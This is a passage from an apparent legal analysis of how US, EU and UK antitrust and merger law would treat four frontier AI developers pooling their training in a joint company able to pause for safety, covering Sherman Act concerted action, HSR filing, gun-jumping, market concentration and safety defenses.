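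Funding could affect Anthropic's vote as well. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $30 billion of it depending on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to documents Anthropic filed before its listing, Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. If those terms still applied, a long pause that slowed Anthropic's sales could cost it money from Google, another parent of the joint company. Anthropic would then have a reason to oppose the pause that had nothing to do with the joint company's profit.

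### The arguments for and against treating a training pool as one firm

The parents would have the best chance of having a pause treated as unilateral if they designed the company to be able to act against their individual wishes. They would appoint directors who worked for none of them and owed their duty to the company, and no parent could remove a director over a vote it disliked. The company would own its chips or hold the rental contracts permanently, and it would keep the only copies of the weights. The parents could not recall staff or computing.

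They would also have to pool profits, including those from their assistants, and divide them in fixed shares. A parent would then earn the same whether a customer chose its assistant or another parent's. The Dayton hospitals had a similar arrangement, which helped persuade two appeals judges that they were a single firm. But pooling profits would remove one of the main differences between a full training pool and a full merger, and the developers might find it simpler to merge.

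A plaintiff would first point to who decided to pause, and would cite *Sealy* to argue that the company was acting for its owners. *American Needle* also cited a 1972 case about Topco, a cooperative that bought groceries for the competing supermarket chains that owned it. The Supreme Court had treated Topco's rules on where each member could sell Topco brands as an agreement among the chains. A training company would likewise supply competing owners with models for their own products. The Court treated three cooperatives as one organization in *Sunkist Growers v. Winckler & Smith* (1962), but the same farmers owned all three and the case involved a special immunity for farm cooperatives.

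Appointing independent directors would partly answer this argument, but the parents would probably write the conditions for a pause into the founding agreement. If that agreement required the company to halt whenever a model failed a safety test, the plaintiff could challenge the requirement as an agreement between the parents, even though they took no part in the later decision. If the agreement left the matter to the directors, their independence would be a stronger defense, but the parents would have less assurance that a pause would ever happen.

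If the parents in a full training pool appointed the directors and kept the profits from their own products, a court would more likely than not treat even a halt to the joint run as concerted action. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate, because the parents have a serious argument under *Dagher* and the Supreme Court has not adopted the government's test. With independent directors, permanent transfer and pooled profits, the halt would have a somewhat better than even chance of counting as unilateral. Under either design, a promise not to train elsewhere or an agreement to delay products would still be concerted action.

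### If Section 1 applies

If a court found concerted action, it would have to decide whether the pause was an unreasonable restraint. The joint company's decision to halt its own training run would have a good chance of being judged under the rule of reason, provided that the developers had formed the company lawfully and actually combined their training. The developers' promise not to train elsewhere might also be judged under that rule if the court accepted that it helped the company do its work.

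An agreement to delay the parents' own products would be much more exposed to antitrust challenge. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a plan to slow development together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. A training pool falls between these, because the parents would invest together but give up control of their separate timetables. Whether safety could justify the lost competition is a separate question, which also arises in merger review.

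If the developers lost on the single-entity question, a plaintiff could demand their internal messages about why they wanted the pause, and the case could last longer than the pause. A judge could bar the parents from enforcing a promise not to train elsewhere, which would leave each free to start again. A judge seems less likely to order the joint company to train a model that its directors thought unsafe. The parents could still owe treble damages to subscribers who proved that the delay had cost them money.

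## Creating the company: which merger rules apply and what may happen before closing

The single-entity argument can help A, B, C and D only once their training company exists. Forming the company would combine competitors, and *Copperweld* left every acquisition of control open to challenge, so the developers would first have to satisfy merger law while they were still rivals.

### Penn-Olin and the founding agreement

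The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1964) that Section 7, which covers acquisitions, applies when two firms start a new company together. Pennsalt made sodium chlorate, which paper mills use to bleach pulp, in Oregon. Olin Mathieson owned a bleaching process that used the chemical. Each had considered building its own plant in the Southeast, where two other producers had about nine-tenths of sales. In 1960 they instead formed Penn-Olin, which they owned equally, and built one plant together in Kentucky.

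Section 7 covers founders' purchases of shares in their own new company. Penn-Olin's founders argued that Section 7 did not apply because Penn-Olin had no business when they bought its shares. The Court disagreed because they had formed Penn-Olin to do business, and it was doing business by the time the government sued.

The trial judge had dismissed the case because he doubted that Pennsalt and Olin would both have built plants. The Supreme Court told him to also consider whether one would have built while the other waited at the edge of the market, ready to enter if prices rose. He dismissed the case again, and in 1967 the justices divided equally, which left his decision in place. The government lost because nobody could show what the founders would have done separately. A plaintiff challenging a training pool would not have that problem, since A, B, C and D already train rival models.

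Section 1 also applies to the founding agreement. In *Texaco v. Dagher*, a 2005 brief in the Equilon case, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that Section 1 "unquestionably applies" when competitors agree to form a joint company that ends competition between them. Texaco conceded this. The Department warned that the per se rule may apply, instead of the usual rule of reason, if the founders do not combine their operations in a way that makes them more efficient. It cited *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951), in which the Supreme Court held that related bearing makers could not excuse an agreement to divide world markets by calling it a joint venture.

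This is a serious risk for a company formed only to pause. If the four developers moved their chips into a company that never trained a model, a plaintiff could argue that they had simply agreed by contract to pause and called the agreement a company. They would have a much better answer if the company trained models, used the pooled computing for safety research, and paused only when a model failed a test.

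### When the agencies treated a joint company as a merger

In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, explaining when they would analyze a joint company as a merger and when they would treat it as a continuing agreement between separate firms. The difference matters because the agencies usually judge a merger once, when it happens, but can review a continuing agreement again whenever it starts to cause harm.

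The guidelines set four conditions for treating a joint venture as a merger. The Justice Department concluded in its brief that Equilon met all four, but a full training pool might not.

| Condition in the 2000 guidelines | Equilon | Full training pool |
|---|---|---|
| The owners compete in the market concerned | Shell and Texaco both refined and sold gasoline | All four developers train frontier models |
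| The company combines their operations in a way that increases efficiency | It took over refineries, pipelines and service stations | Probably, if the company trains models; doubtful if it exists only to stop |
| The combination ends all competition among the owners in that market | Shell and Texaco stopped refining and selling gasoline separately in the United States | Yes for training, but the developers still sell rival assistants |
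| The company does not end within a limited period, ordinarily ten years, under its own terms | Its initial term was 20 years | Depends on the founding agreement |

The third condition depends on how the agencies define the market. The pool would end all competition among its owners if the market were the training of frontier models, but not if it were AI assistants, where the agencies would see four competitors sharing a supplier.

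Shell and Texaco could end Equilon by mutual consent at any time, and after five years either could leave on two years' notice. The government could still treat it as a merger despite these rights, because Equilon had no fixed end date within ten years. A training pool that expired automatically after five years would have failed the fourth condition for merger treatment, even if none of its owners could leave early. This would be awkward for developers who want a temporary pause, because a short-lived company looks more like an agreement between competitors.

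### The withdrawal of the guidelines

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024. They said the guidelines did not address modern business combinations or fast-changing technologies such as AI, according to comments to the agencies from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented, partly because the agencies offered no replacement.

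In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on business collaborations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal of the previous guidance had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies asked which types of collaboration needed clearer rules, and whether new technologies and business models, including information sharing, should have separate guidance.

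The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia replied that the old test for merger treatment was too narrow. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, they warned that companies could design "mergers in all but name" to avoid merger scrutiny, and they opposed exceptions for particular industries. A five-year training pool is the kind of arrangement that worries them. By contrast, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security. But it relied on Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would exclude naked agreements on output from any safe harbor. That exclusion would probably cover a contract pause.

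The agencies had issued no replacement by mid-November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance. The four conditions therefore have no official force. Lawyers can still use them to predict the agencies' thinking, particularly because the states endorsed most of the old framework, but cannot treat them as a promise.

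### Notification under the HSR Act

The HSR Act requires the parties to large deals to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and to wait before closing. Since February 17, 2026, the Act has covered deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026). For deals worth up to $535.5 million, the parties must file only if one has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other has roughly ten times as much. Above that amount, their size does not matter. The Act has various exemptions, but none obviously fits a company that would take over the training of frontier models.

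The filing fee rises with the value of the deal, from $35,000 to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more, according to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026).

The parties then wait 30 days while the agencies decide which of them will review the deal and whether it needs a closer look. If it does, the reviewing agency sends a "second request" for documents and data, which can take months to answer. This extends the waiting period until 30 days after the parties have substantially complied. Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* counts 41 second requests in the year to September 2025, about 2 percent of reported deals. Thirty-two of the requests concerned deals worth $500 million or more. A company that combined the training of four leading AI developers would almost certainly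 receive one.

The agencies have tried to make second requests less burdensome. Since July 2026, according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), the Justice Department has let some parties produce a small set of priority documents first. The department may then close the investigation, narrow its request or require full compliance. This process could help where one fact decides the case, but a training pool would raise too many questions for a short review to settle.

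The agencies cannot block a deal themselves and must ask a court for an injunction. If the waiting period ends and no court has granted one, the parties have a year to close before they must file again.

A much longer notification form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026, in a suit brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Epstein Becker Green's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* reports that, by the FTC's own account, the new form more than tripled the time and cost of filing, and that the agency could not identify an unlawful deal that had gone unnoticed under the old form. The old form returned on March 19, when a federal appeals court refused to keep the ruling on hold. Companies may still use the longer form, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit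 Ends Stay* (2026).

The government's appeal is on hold until December 31, and the agencies hope to propose another form by then. Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update* (2026) reports that they received 55 comments, including requests from lawyers and trade groups to drop the items that cost most to prepare.

Even the old form requires each filer to submit studies that discuss the deal's effect on competition and were prepared for its officers and directors. For a training pool, those studies would probably discuss the pause. An agency would learn within days whether the developers expected the company to save money, make models safer or relieve the pressure to release them.

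### A corporation or an LLC

The legal form of the training company could determine whether its founders have to notify anyone. Suppose A, B, C and D each take a 25 percent stake, worth $10 billion, in a company worth $40 billion.

If the company is a corporation and the stakes are voting shares, 16 CFR 801.40, on the formation of joint ventures and other corporations, applies. It treats each parent as a buyer and the new company as the business it buys into. Each parent would acquire shares worth far more than $535.5 million, so each would have to file and pay $2.46 million, or $9.84 million in total, even though none of them would control the company.

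If the company is a limited liability company (LLC), 16 CFR 801.50 applies, and a founder has to file only if it acquires control. Under the HSR rules, a firm controls an LLC if it has a right to at least half of the LLC's profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves. With 25 percent each, none of the parents would control the LLC, so none would have to report its formation. If A took 50 percent of the profits and the others shared the rest, only A would have to file.

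Votes do not count in the HSR control test for LLCs, so A could have the right to appoint most of an LLC's managers and still not control it. In a corporation, a contractual right to appoint half the directors is enough for control. The LLC test is therefore very different from the courts' Section 1 test, which depends heavily on who makes the decisions.

The developers could still have to file later. If they set up an LLC with a little cash and moved their chips and model weights into it the following year, the rules would treat the LLC as buying those assets, and the LLC might then have to notify the agencies itself. Developers who want to rely on 801.50 would need to commit their contributions when they form the company.

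The HSR rules also let the agencies disregard a device that companies use to avoid filing. Choosing an LLC for tax or management reasons is common and probably safe, but splitting a single deal into parts is riskier. Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices, bought JC Medical for just under the reporting threshold and promised to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The government alleged that the investment was partly payment for JC Medical. In November 2026 a court approved a settlement in which Edwards and Genesis will pay $12 million, the largest penalty yet for failing to file, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Both companies deny breaking the law.

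### Equilon's review without a filing

A deal can be illegal even if nobody has to report it. Section 7 has no minimum deal size, and the HSR Act preserves the agencies' right to sue over a deal whether or not they have reviewed it.

Equilon was an LLC, and its founders did not have to report its formation under the HSR Act. The FTC and the attorneys general of four western states investigated anyway. They had good reason to, since Shell and Texaco were putting 12 refineries, about 22,000 branded service stations and about 24,000 employees into Equilon and its sister companies.

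The FTC reviewed the plan as though Shell and Texaco were merging completely and owned nothing except the businesses they were combining. It alleged that the original plan would harm competition in seven markets. Its 1998 order let the combination go ahead but required the companies to sell some overlapping businesses, including Shell's refinery at Anacortes, Washington.

Antitrust concerns about a training pool would be harder to resolve by selling assets than those about an oil merger. An oil company can sell one refinery to a competitor and keep the rest because fuel markets are partly local, but frontier training has no local markets. To preserve competition, the FTC would have to leave at least one capable developer outside the pool, and the others might then refuse to pause.

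The Justice Department's brief in *Dagher* also pointed out that Equilon did not supply its owners with an input. The training company would supply one, so the agencies would have the concern about joint suppliers that the government raised in *American Needle*.

Federal clearance does not stop states or consumers from suing. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed California to seek the breakup of a supermarket merger that the FTC had approved with conditions. The Justice Department closed its investigation of Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in June 2026, but 12 states sued to stop the deal in July. They settled in September in return for promises about film releases and news coverage. Consumers also sued, and their case continued after the deal closed on October 6, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026).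 AI subscribers could bring the same kind of suit against a training pool.

### Why the developers could not pause during the review

Until the deal closes, A, B, C and D are separate competitors. If they agreed to stop training while the government reviewed their plan, that agreement would be a contract pause, and Section 1 would apply in full. Antitrust lawyers call it gun-jumping when companies act as though they have combined before they are allowed to.

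Gun-jumping can violate both the HSR Act and Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The HSR Act forbids a buyer from taking control of the other business during the waiting period, with penalties of more than $50,000 a day. Section 1 applies until the parties close, whether or not they had to file. If founders used an LLC to avoid the HSR waiting period, Section 1 would still bar them from coordinating their training before the company took it over.

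The government has already punished companies for cutting output before merger review ended. In 2014 SierraPine closed a particleboard mill in Oregon and helped move its customers to Flakeboard, which had agreed to buy the mill, while the Justice Department was still reviewing the sale. The department sued under the Sherman Act and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Although the companies had already abandoned the sale, they paid $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard gave up $1.15 million in profit.

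In a more recent case, Verdun Oil agreed in 2021 to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. The government alleged that EP immediately let Verdun and its sister company XCL Resources take over many of its decisions, and that these included stopping new wells in Utah, where EP and XCL competed. The halt left EP short of oil to deliver to its customers. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, then the largest American penalty for gun-jumping. A joint halt to training runs before closing would resemble the halt to drilling, and the companies would still be competitors even if their motive was safety.

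Developers may plan their joint company before closing, but they need to be careful about what information they exchange. To value each contribution, they would need to learn about one another's chips, contracts and unreleased models. Merging companies usually give such information only to outside advisers or to a small "clean team" of employees who do not work on competing products.

Each developer could still decide independently to delay its own training run, perhaps because the joint company would take over its staff in two months. But a plaintiff could offer the pending deal as evidence that the four had ample opportunity to agree on the delay, so each would need records showing that it decided alone.

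The review could speed up the race for a while. If a developer's share of the company depended on how good its models were, it would have a reason to train better models before closing. The four could remove that incentive by fixing their shares on the day they signed, but they could not agree to stop training before closing.

### Review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The developers sell their assistants in Europe, so authorities there might review the company too. The European Commission's main test for reviewing a deal requires the companies to have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two of them to each have EU sales above €250 million. A pool of the largest developers would probably meet this test.

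The Commission reviews a new joint company as a merger only if the parents jointly control it and it is "full-function", meaning it can operate as an independent business for the long term. Parents have joint control if each can block major decisions, such as the budget. If any three of the four parents could outvote the other, and the majority changed from one decision to the next, they would normally not have joint control. Majority voting would help the developers argue that they are one firm under US antitrust law, but it could take their company outside EU merger review.

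The full-function requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a company that sells mainly to its own parents usually does not qualify, and a full training pool would supply only its four parents. The Commission would probably judge the pool under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1. If the company also sold models to outsiders and qualified, the Commission would still check whether it led the parents to coordinate in markets where they competed, and the parties would have to wait for clearance before closing.

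National authorities can review some companies that the Commission does not. German merger law, for example, covers a purchase of 25 percent of a company's shares, even if the company is not full-function. Each of the four parents would buy exactly 25 percent.

In the United Kingdom, companies generally do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal, but it can investigate one on its own initiative and order the businesses to stay separate while it does. It can act when one company gains "material influence" over another, which is less than control, if the deal also meets tests based on UK sales or market share.

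The CMA has looked at AI deals that were not structured as mergers. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff, together with a license to its technology, could count as a merger, but cleared the deal. In 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained enough additional control. If four developers moved their training staff and models into one company, the CMA could probably review the deal as a merger, whatever they called it.

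## Whether the combination would survive merger review

Once A, B, C and D had notified the agencies and answered their questions, the FTC or the Justice Department would decide whether to ask a court to block the training company. The four would need a strong defense under Section 7 because they would be ending competition among themselves in frontier training. That defense would be difficult because they want the company so that they can pause, and the government would describe the pause as the harm.

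### The presumption against concentrated markets

Under Section 7, a court must identify a market, meaning a group of products and an area in which sellers compete, and then predict how the deal would affect it. The government must show that harm is reasonably probable, but not that it is certain.

The Supreme Court made this easier for the government in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second and third largest banks in Philadelphia and its neighboring counties had agreed to merge. The federal official who supervised national banks approved the merger, but the Justice Department sued. The combined bank would have had at least 30 percent of the area's commercial banking. The Court held that when a merger produces a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, courts must block it unless the companies clearly show that it is unlikely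 to harm competition. The Court did not specify the lowest undue share, but it thought 30 percent was clearly enough.

Courts now usually follow the steps set out in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The government first defines a market and shows that the merger would make it highly concentrated, which creates a presumption of harm. The companies then offer evidence that the market shares are misleading or that something else will protect customers. If they succeed, the government has to prove its case without the presumption. The more concentrated the market would become, the more evidence the companies need.

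The agencies measure concentration with the HHI, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. Ten firms with 10 percent each give an HHI of 1,000, two equal firms give 5,000, and a single seller gives 10,000. Under the DOJ and FTC's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), the agencies presume that a merger is illegal in either of these cases:

- The HHI would be above 1,800 after the merger and would have risen by more than 100.
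- The merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI would have risen by more than 100.

The 2023 guidelines restored the HHI threshold that the agencies used from 1982 to 2010, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Between 2010 and 2023, the agencies presumed harm only if a merger left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200.

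The Biden administration issued the 2023 guidelines, and the Trump administration has kept them. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), they still shape the agencies' reviews, and the third-quarter issue of Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) used them to explain how the FTC had handled a hospital sale that September. The guidelines state enforcement policy and do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Judges often cite the agencies' guidelines, but a judge who thought the 1,800 threshold too low could apply a higher one.

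### Which market the developers compete in

No court has defined a market for frontier AI. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, identify market definition as the particular challenge in AI cases, because a court might treat models, chips and cloud services as separate markets or as one integrated business. Keyte, Song and Li (2024), in *Generative AI*, describe four layers: inputs such as data and chips, the development of models, their release to other developers, and the products that people use. The training pool would combine its owners' work in the second layer and supply their businesses in the fourth.

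Economists test a proposed market by imagining that one company owned every product in it. The market is broad enough if that company could profitably raise the price a little or make the product slightly worse. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month for a frontier assistant and each cost $8 to serve. A single owner of all the assistants would earn $1,200 a month. At $21, it would earn more if no more than seven people left. If eight or more switched to something else, such as a free model they could run themselves, the market would have to include that product too.

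The government could propose at least three markets. One is frontier models sold to businesses that build them into their own software. A company whose product depends on having the best available model may have no good substitute, and that would support a narrow market.

Another market is consumer assistants, where the boundaries are less clear. Many people use assistants for free, so market shares based on revenue would leave them out, while shares based on the number of users would count an occasional visitor the same as a daily subscriber. Search engines might also belong in this market. In September 2025 a federal judge deciding remedies for Google's search monopoly found that generative AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, as Berin and colleagues recount. The developers could cite that finding to argue that their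 assistants have many rivals.

The government could also define a market for frontier research. Under their 2017 guidelines on licensing intellectual property, the agencies do this only when the ability to do the research depends on specialized assets or characteristics of particular firms. Frontier training qualifies because it requires very large numbers of advanced chips and staff who know how to use them.

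*Illumina v. FTC* (2023) would help the government here. Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, which developed a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Other companies needed Illumina's machines to develop similar tests. A federal appeals court accepted a market for researching, developing and selling these tests, even though Grail's rivals were still working on theirs. The court sent the case back to the FTC for a different reason, and Illumina then divested Grail.

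Published market shares would not be conclusive, partly because some come from companies with an interest in the result. Menlo Ventures, for example, publishes estimates of what businesses spend on each developer's models and is an investor in Anthropic. The agencies can demand each company's own sales, usage and computing records, so they would not need to rely on such estimates.

The developers would want the market to include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of these. They could also point to the number of models. Keyte and colleagues report that by April 2024 the CMA had counted more than 300 publicly available foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), over 120 of them released since the previous September. But the count doesn't measure how many could replace a frontier model for a demanding customer.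 Some buyers also refuse Chinese models, and several American states have barred DeepSeek from government devices.

This argument could undermine the reason for the pool. If open-weight and Chinese models are good enough to protect American customers, their developers are probably close enough to the frontier to continue the race while the pool pauses. A model that is a year behind might hold down subscription prices without being dangerous, but its developer would catch up during a long pause.

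### The HHI for the four developers

Suppose A has 35 percent of the market, B 30 percent, C 20 percent, and D and two other developers 5 percent each. The squares of these shares (1,225, 900, 400, 25, 25 and 25) add up to an HHI of 2,600. That is above the 1,800 threshold, so any merger that raised the HHI by more than 100 would face the presumption.

| Combination | Share of the combined firm | HHI afterwards | Rise |
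|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,600 | – |
| C and D | 25 percent | 2,800 | 200 |
| A, B, C and D | 90 percent | 8,150 | 5,550 |

A combination of all four would exceed both of the agencies' tests. It would raise the HHI by more than 50 times the amount needed for the presumption, and the combined firm would have three times the share that the Supreme Court considered too much in *Philadelphia National Bank*.

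A combination of C and D would also meet the HHI test, although it would have less than 30 percent of the market. It would have narrowly escaped the presumption under the 2010 guidelines, which required a rise of more than 200. C and D would have a reasonable chance of rebutting the presumption if D was falling behind. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because one had already committed most of its reserves to existing customers and could not compete for much new business. D might similarly show that it did not have enough computing power to train another competitive model. But combining C and D would not stop A or B, which together have 65 percent of the market.

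These figures best describe a full merger. In a full training pool, the four would still sell rival assistants, so the government could not simply add up their shares of the assistant market. Its case would be stronger if it sued over the research market. The 2017 licensing guidelines let the agencies assign equal shares to firms that are about equally able to do the research. A market of six equal developers would have an HHI of about 1,667, and a pool of four of them would raise it to 5,000. The presumption would therefore apply even if D were assigned the same share as A.

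### Fewer training efforts and a slower race

The loss of competition in research would be the government's most natural theory of harm. A developer trains a better model partly to win customers from its rivals. Suppose B could spend $1 billion on a training run that would earn it $1.5 billion in profit before that cost, including $800 million from customers who left A. B would gain $500 million. If one company owned both A and B, the $800 million would only move from A to B, and the company would lose $300 million on the run. It would probably cancel the run, although customers would have liked the better model.

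Combining four training programs could also reduce the variety of research. Suppose each program independently has a 30 percent chance of finding an important improvement. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 76 percent. A joint program with more computing power might have a 50 percent chance, and so be less likely to find the improvement than the four working separately. The joint program would do better if the four were nearly identical, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

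Economists have long disagreed about whether competition or size does more for innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with some protection from competition were better able to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist has less reason to invent, because its new product replaces sales it was already making. The developers could rely on Schumpeter if they pooled their computing for research that none of them could do alone, but his argument is of little use to a company that has stopped training.

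Courts do not always accept claims about lost innovation. In 2026 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the state's suit accusing oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. The court found too little legal support for the state's theories of reduced innovation and product variety, according to Skadden. The ruling would give the developers only limited protection, because Michigan had to show that the alleged conspiracy had injured it, and the court thought most of the harms were too indirect. The federal government can sue under Section 7 before a merger has injured anyone.

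In an ordinary merger case, the government has to predict that the combined firm will cut output or slow its research, and the companies deny it. The four developers could hardly deny it, because their board papers, public statements and founding agreement would show that the company was meant to be able to stop training. A benign motive would not help them much. In his 1918 opinion on the rule of reason, Justice Brandeis wrote that good intentions do not save a harmful restraint, but that evidence of intent is useful because it helps a court predict what will happen. The developers' stated intent would help a court predict that the company would pause training.

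John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs limited their options by describing their plans as a slowdown. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in September 2026 that he thought they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and presented any delay in releases as a consequence. But he also pointed out that competition economists look mainly at whether an arrangement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose, so a different description would help only if the company's plans had changed too.

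### Efficiencies, a failing firm and entry

Merging companies often argue that the merger will save money or improve their products. The agencies count these efficiencies only if the companies can verify them, could not achieve them without the merger, and would use them in a way that prevents a loss of competition. The savings also must not come from giving customers worse terms.

Suppose the four developers each plan to spend $10 billion on similar training runs. If they could produce an equally good model together for $15 billion, they would save $25 billion and might pass some of that on to customers. A court would ask whether they could get most of the saving by sharing data centers while each still trained its own models. If the joint company paused development, it would save the whole $40 billion, but only by producing no new model, so the saving would not count as an efficiency.

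Courts are skeptical even of better arguments than this. In *FTC v. H.J. Heinz Co.* (2001), the second and third largest American makers of jarred baby food wanted to merge to compete with Gerber, which had about 65 percent of the market. They had evidence of large savings, but the appeals court in Washington ruled that the FTC was entitled to an injunction. The merger would have raised the HHI by 510 points, and the court said that a merger in such a concentrated market required extraordinary efficiencies. The pool of A, B, C and D would raise the HHI by more than ten times as much.

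The failing-firm defense allows a merger if one of the companies would otherwise leave the market. The company must show that it faces a grave probability of failure, that it has little or no prospect of reorganizing in bankruptcy, and that it has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Losing money is not enough, which matters because AI developers can lose billions and still attract investors.

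The FTC applied this standard strictly in 2026. Fairfield Medical Center, a rural Ohio hospital that reported an operating loss of more than $37 million in 2025, wanted to sell itself to OhioHealth, a large local competitor. Mondaq reports that FTC staff doubted Fairfield had searched hard enough for another buyer. Fairfield widened its search, received several offers, and joined Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area. Two FTC commissioners later said they expect a seller to give all potential buyers equal information and enough time, among other things, according to Legal 500. If D were failing, a cloud company or another developer outside the pool would very likely want its staff and chips. Even if D had no other buyer, its troubles would not justify including A, B and C.

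The developers could also argue that new competitors would replace the competition they removed. The agencies ask whether entry would be quick, likely and large enough to do so. A new frontier developer would need scarce chips, electricity and experienced staff, and the pool would have taken much of the supply. If entry were easy, the presumption would weaken, but a new company could then train the model that the pool had decided not to build. The four would not have the soccer investors' defense in *Fraser*, that they had created a new market.

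None of these defenses seems likely to succeed for a pool of all four. If the government challenged the pool and proved a market for frontier training, a court would very probably block it unless the court accepted safety as a reason for reducing competition.

### Safety as a justification for less competition

The banks in *Philadelphia National Bank* argued that Philadelphia needed a larger bank that could make bigger loans, compete with the New York banks for large customers, and help the region's economy grow. The Supreme Court did not dispute that these were good things, but it held that a merger that may substantially lessen competition is unlawful even if, on some reckoning of "social or economic debits and credits", it might do more good than harm. The Court wrote that judges were not equipped to make that choice and that Congress had already made it by passing Section 7.

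The Court took the same approach to public safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a Section 1 case. The society had tens of thousands of members who designed bridges, buildings and factories. Its code of ethics prohibited members from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. A client could choose an engineer by reputation, negotiate a price, and move on to another engineer if they did not agree, but could not compare bids.

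The government sued, and the society defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether this was true and called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition and does not allow courts to ask whether competition itself is good or bad. The Court repeated the point in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it held that the social value of college sports did not entitle them to special treatment.

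Developers who claimed that racing makes AI unsafe would be arguing much as the engineers did. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has given a version of the usual answer, that no lab can ignore safety because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That is true when a model malfunctions for its own users, but it is less convincing about a disaster that mainly injures people who never bought the model.

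David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered the most promising reply. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements that prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary-restraints doctrine protects them. He is arguing that customers will get more AI in the long run if developers are careful now, which a court could accept without valuing safety above competition.

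Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, after which governments would shut the industry down for ten years. Releasing the model would, on average, deprive customers of half a year of AI services. A three-month delay that removed the danger would deprive them of less, particularly because they could keep using existing models in the meantime.

Lawrence's argument avoids part of the problem in *Philadelphia National Bank*, because the benefit would go to customers in the same market as the harm. But the benefit would have to be as large as the example assumes, and nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster well enough to prove that in court. If the developers also counted the lives saved and the damage avoided in the rest of the economy, they would be relying on the wider weighing of social costs and benefits that the Court refused to do. The ancillary-restraints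 doctrine would not help either if the developers had created the company only to stop development.

Lawrence was also writing about agreements. In a merger case, the developers would have to overcome the presumption from concentration. A court that accepted the need to delay one model for three months could still reject a combination that permanently ended competition in training.

Another reply, which Felstead thinks may have merit, is that frontier AI differs in kind from engineering. The stronger distinction is the scale of the harm. Engineers' mistakes are local, and others can learn from them, while some AI researchers fear a mistake that nobody could reverse. AI's risks also fall mostly on outsiders, but this does not set it apart, since a badly designed bridge kills people who never hired the engineer.

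The details of the engineers' ban may help the developers more. The Supreme Court emphasized that the ban covered every project, however simple, and every client, however expert. The engineers had no evidence about the particular jobs on which they refused to compete. A company that stopped training only after an independent test found a specific danger would have evidence for its decision and would restrict much less. Zuckerberg drew a similar line between refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe and giving up on making better cars.

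A court might therefore treat a narrow pause more leniently than the engineers' code, probably by doubting that the pause reduced competition much. It is unlikely to hold openly that safety can outweigh a substantial loss of competition, because it would then have to depart from both *Philadelphia National Bank* and *Professional Engineers*.

### Conditions that the agencies could attach

The agencies might prefer to negotiate. The second-quarter 2026 issue of Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward told the Antitrust Division to seek settlements. Politics would also affect the outcome. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. According to Clubic, FTC chairman Ferguson said that President Trump would make the final decision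 on any AI policy.

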